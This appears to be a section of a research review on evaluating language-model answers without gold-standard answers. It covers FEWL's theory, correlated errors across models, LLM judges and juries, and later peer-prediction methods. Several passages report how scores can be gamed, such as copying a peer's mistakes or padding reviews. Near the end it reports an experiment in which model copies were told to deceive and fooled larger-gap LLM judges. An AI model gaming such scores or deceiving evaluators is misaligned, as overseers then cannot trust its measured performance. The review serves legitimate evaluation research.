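Much of FEWL's claimed cost of under $0.30 per 1,000 samples is paid only once per question, because the references' answers and the list of wrong answers can be reused to score every answer to it. FEWL therefore costs least per answer when many models answer the same questions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it is slower than comparing an answer with an existing gold-standard answer, so it saves money only if nobody has written one.

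No one appears to have published an independent retest of FEWL, on newer models or the original ones. Better test data now exist. Namjoo and colleagues released a version of Truthful-QA with 476 questions, chosen so that their six-feature classifier gets only 52.2% of the answers right. This version wouldn't solve the problem of models having seen the questions in training.

*GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (López-Ponce, Salas-Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) cites FEWL as background but doesn't use it. The paper describes an entry in a competition for marking the false parts of model answers. The system retrieves Wikipedia pages and has a language model write a reference answer from them. It came 19th of 44 in English. For 50 of the 154 English questions, the reference answer only stated that the retrieved text didn't contain the relevant information. FEWL's reference models avoid this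 failure because they answer without retrieved text, but they provide no source that a person could check.

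## When agreement between models is evidence of truth

Wei and colleagues back FEWL with a theorem about a model's average score over many questions. Let *A* be any model under test and *A*\* the best one, defined as the model that would score highest if gold-standard answers took the place of the reference LLMs' answers. Under the theorem's assumptions,

E[FEWL(*A*\*, references)] ≥ E[FEWL(*A*, references)]

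where E stands for the average over all questions. In words, no model outscores the best one on average, even though the references make mistakes.

### The proof

The proof relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. Suppose someone changes some of the best model's answers at random, without looking at the questions or at a reference's answers. By the data processing inequality, the changed answers cannot have more mutual information with the reference's answers than the originals did.

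For a single reference *h*, the argument is one line:

FEWL(*A*, *h*) ≤ I(*A*; *h*) ≤ I(*A*\*; *h*) = FEWL(*A*\*, *h*)

Here I is mutual information, measured with an f-divergence. A model's score never exceeds its mutual information with the reference, whichever function compares the answers. The step from *A* to *A*\* follows from the data processing inequality. The final equality holds only if the comparison function is optimal for the best model's answers. Multiplying by each reference's weight and summing over the references gives the theorem.

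In the yes-or-no example of peer prediction, a perfectly truthful model scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, which is higher than the careful reporter's 0.32.

The theorem covers only first place. Extending it to rank two other models would require one model's answers to be a degraded version of the other's, which is unlikely if one is better at history and the other at medicine. A reference that is accurate only on history would give the model that is better at history a higher score, even if the other were right more often overall. FEWL put five models in the correct order in the experiments, which is more than the theorem guarantees. The inequality also allows ties. If the references are uninformative about the subject, every model has an expected score of zero and the theorem still holds.

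### Testing the assumptions

Wei and colleagues assume that each reference has the same expertise weight on every question, which is odd for a method designed to weight references question by question. They argue that the questions in a single-field test, such as one on linear algebra, require fairly similar expertise. They add that the weights will also vary little between questions if one reference is far better than the rest or if all are about equally good.

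The theorem's inequality holds for each reference separately, so it holds for any fixed weights, including equal ones and ones that favor the worst reference. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer FEWL's expertise weights to a plain average, and only the experiments support them.

The assumption of conditional independence is more demanding. Once the best model's answer is known, a reference's answer must not help predict the tested model's answer, so their mistakes must be unrelated. Wei and colleagues defend this mostly in terms of wording, describing how a reference's "Nothing happens" could be turned into the best model's fuller sentence about eating watermelon seeds. They do not discuss two models that have learned the same myth. The assumption also fails if a weaker model and a reference both correctly answer a question that the best model gets wrong.

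The table shows what happens in the yes-or-no example if a model copies a peer's answers, including the mistakes. Every peer is right 90% of the time, the peers err independently of one another, and the score is an average over the peers.

| Model under test | One peer | Two peers | Three peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
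| Copies one of the peers | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

With one or two peers, the copier scores higher than a model that is always right. Adding a third peer puts the always-right model ahead, but only because the third peer's errors are independent of the others'. A model that copies only some of a peer's mistakes can also outscore the always-right model. With one peer, a model that is right on 95% of the questions the peer gets right and repeats half of the peer's mistakes scores 0.405.

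The remaining assumption, that semantic similarity acts as the optimal comparison function, is false. The optimal function depends on how often two answers occur together, not on whether they mean the same. A model that always gives the wrong yes-or-no answer has as much mutual information with the peer as a perfectly truthful one, because reversing its answers recovers the truth, so both would score 0.40 with the optimal function. With plain agreement, the model that is always wrong scores 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. Similarity likewise makes FEWL more sensible than its theory, but it also means the guarantee no longer applies.

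For written answers, shared errors may violate the assumption about semantic similarity rather than conditional independence. If every question has its own best answer, that answer identifies the question, and models that run separately are independent once the question is fixed. Two models that share a myth would therefore still satisfy conditional independence. But the optimal comparison function would have to give the true answer credit for appearing alongside the myth, whereas semantic similarity gives more credit to repeating the myth.

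### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

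Part of this agreement may be because some wrong options are more plausible than others, which the random baseline doesn't account for. The cause hardly matters for FEWL, since a false answer gains support either way. Multiple choice also limits the number of possible mistakes, so agreement rates could be lower for written answers.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate reference models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them.

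Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others, much as FEWL uses a reference's answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Even a perfect model could score no higher than the judge's accuracy, because it would disagree with the judge whenever the judge was wrong. This seriously limits the use of FEWL on a new model that is better than the available references.

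Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, published in September, studied LLM judges, which are language models asked directly to rate or compare answers. They ran five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges, and had them choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

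*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation]

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. This figure describes how precisely the judges' votes measure an average. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, or mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on the main dataset, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between a strong judge's errors and a small open model's was 0.07.

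This is a problem for FEWL because its expertise weights favor the most accurate references, which tend to make the most similar errors. Adding weaker references for variety does not always help, though. The majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven, even though the mixed group provided more independent evidence. On a second dataset, on response safety, the strong judges were much less accurate, and the mixed group scored 71.3% to their 68.0%.

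### Where consensus works

Agreement is much better evidence when wrong answers can differ in many ways. Ning Liu, a different researcher from Yang Liu, tested this on reasoning problems in *LLMs as a Jury* (July 2026). Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, also solved each problem once without seeing one another's work, and Liu used their most common answer to select a candidate.

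On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this method selected a correct answer to 17. The other 13 had no correct candidate, so no selection method could have done better. Choosing the most common answer among Qwen3-235B's 12 solutions to each problem gave 11 correct answers, and having a single model score the candidates gave 9. The panel also beat the single-model scorer on the six other benchmarks, though often by much less. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the panel was right on 35.9% and the scorer on 26.3%.

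Ning Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, which no method based on agreement can detect. The rate was zero on the AIME problems and 0.4% on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark. It was 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. But it was also 4.0% on the olympiad mathematics problems, so the contrast between mathematics and science is less clear than the paper suggests. On GPQA, all four models agreed on about 26 of the 198 questions and were right on 20 of them, so the 3.0% figure rests on just six questions.

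The paper's mathematical model explains how correlation produces such cases. The chance that *M* models all give the same wrong answer is

(chance that all *M* err) × *s*^*M*

where *s* is the chance that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. If four models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they all err on 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of questions. With an error correlation of 0.47, the average that Ning Liu measured between models from different developers, they all err on about 11%. If *s* is 0.5, they unanimously give the same wrong answer on 0.7% of questions, and if *s* is 0.9, on 7.5%.

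A benchmark of popular misconceptions, such as Truthful-QA, is likely to have a high *s*, so it is a hard case for FEWL. A question with a numerical answer and no obvious trap is much easier. Ning Liu's comparison also has the advantage that a program can check whether two final answers are identical, while FEWL has to rely on semantic similarity.

### Later methods

Several research groups have since developed other ways to score answers without a gold standard. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, introduced GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information). Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, proposed TVD-MI, which, like FEWL, is based on total variation distance. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, rewarded models for judgments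 that matched those of their peers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train models.

| Method | What earns a high score | Main assumption | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEWL | Resembling references' answers to this question more than their answers to others | Answers are independent given the best model's answer | Factual questions |
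| GEM | Making a reference text easier to predict | Answers are independent given the task | Mainly peer reviews |
| TVD-MI | Being recognizable as a response to the same source as another response | A manipulator can only alter its own information | Translations, summaries, peer reviews |
| Peer Elicitation Games | Giving verdicts that vary with other models' verdicts | Verdicts are independent given the truth | Multiple-choice questions |
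| Qiu and colleagues' method | Helping a weak model predict another model's answer | Models share background beliefs, or the pool is large and diverse | Questions from 85 subject areas |

All four later methods address manipulation, meaning attempts to get a high score without giving a better answer. None of them can detect an unintentional mistake that the models share.

GEM scores a text by how much including it in a language model's prompt raises the log probability the model assigns to a reference text. Another model first rewrites both texts to remove differences of style. In a test using reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, padding the reviews with meaningless sentences raised the scores from a GPT-4o judge but not those from GEM. The judge also gave higher scores to fictitious reviews based only on a paper's abstract, while GEM gave them lower scores.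 However, on about 180 student reviews, the judge's scores correlated slightly better with an instructor's grades (0.54, compared with 0.48 for the best version of GEM).

Xu and colleagues require references that contain original human information. They warn that if GPT-4o had written all the references, it might unfairly get the highest score. This requirement is the most direct protection against shared errors in any of the four methods, and FEWL omits it by design.

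TVD-MI replaces FEWL's similarity score with a language model's judgment of whether two responses come from the same source. The score is the share of real pairs that the model recognizes, plus the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, minus 1. If it recognizes 90% of the real pairs and rejects 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.70. Unlike FEWL's practical formula, this score is a lower bound on the total variation distance, apart from sampling error, no matter how inaccurate the model's judgments are.

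Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI with about 30 prompts per dataset, some asking for faithful responses and others for distorted or lazy ones. They then made superficial changes to the responses for one dataset, such as changing the case of some letters. TVD-MI still separated pairs of faithful responses from mixed pairs with an AUC of at least 0.71, while an LLM judge that could see the source scored as low as 0.54, close to chance. They did not test responses padded with details from the source to increase the overlap.

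They also state that the method measures information shared with peers, not correctness. In their tests on news summaries, for example, summaries with an invented conspiracy theory scored 0.62, almost as high as the human-written ones at 0.64, presumably because the altered summaries still contained many details of the original story.

Chen and colleagues' method is meant to improve answers rather than measure them. Several models judge whether an answer is correct, and the reward for each pair of models depends on the determinant of a two-by-two table of their verdicts. This determinant is the product of the two shares in which they agree minus the product of the two in which they disagree. It is zero when the verdicts are independent. In the yes-or-no example, a perfectly truthful model gets 0.45² − 0.05² = 0.20, but a model that copies its peer gets 0.50² = 0.25.

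The method assumes that the models' verdicts are independent given the truth, which rules out such copying. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the models run separately. But separate runs make verdicts independent only for a given question, and two models can still repeat a myth that both learned in training. In the experiments, the majority vote of three small models reached 70.7% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 60.0% with the best alternative method. On GPQA it reached only 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

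Qiu and colleagues' score resembles GEM's, but the model that calculates the probabilities can be far weaker than the models being tested. In one experiment, they told some copies of a model to be honest and others to deceive. LLM judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. The researchers think this is because a weak model cannot solve the problem itself, so its predictions depend heavily on whether the answer it sees is informative.

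This protection depends on the other participants in the group. In a group of four, with a 7-billion-parameter model making the predictions, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers usually still scored higher.

Resisting deception is also different from recognizing correct answers. A model that believes a myth is not deceiving anyone, and its answers will make those of other models that believe the myth easier to predict. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, the category closest to FEWL's factual questions.
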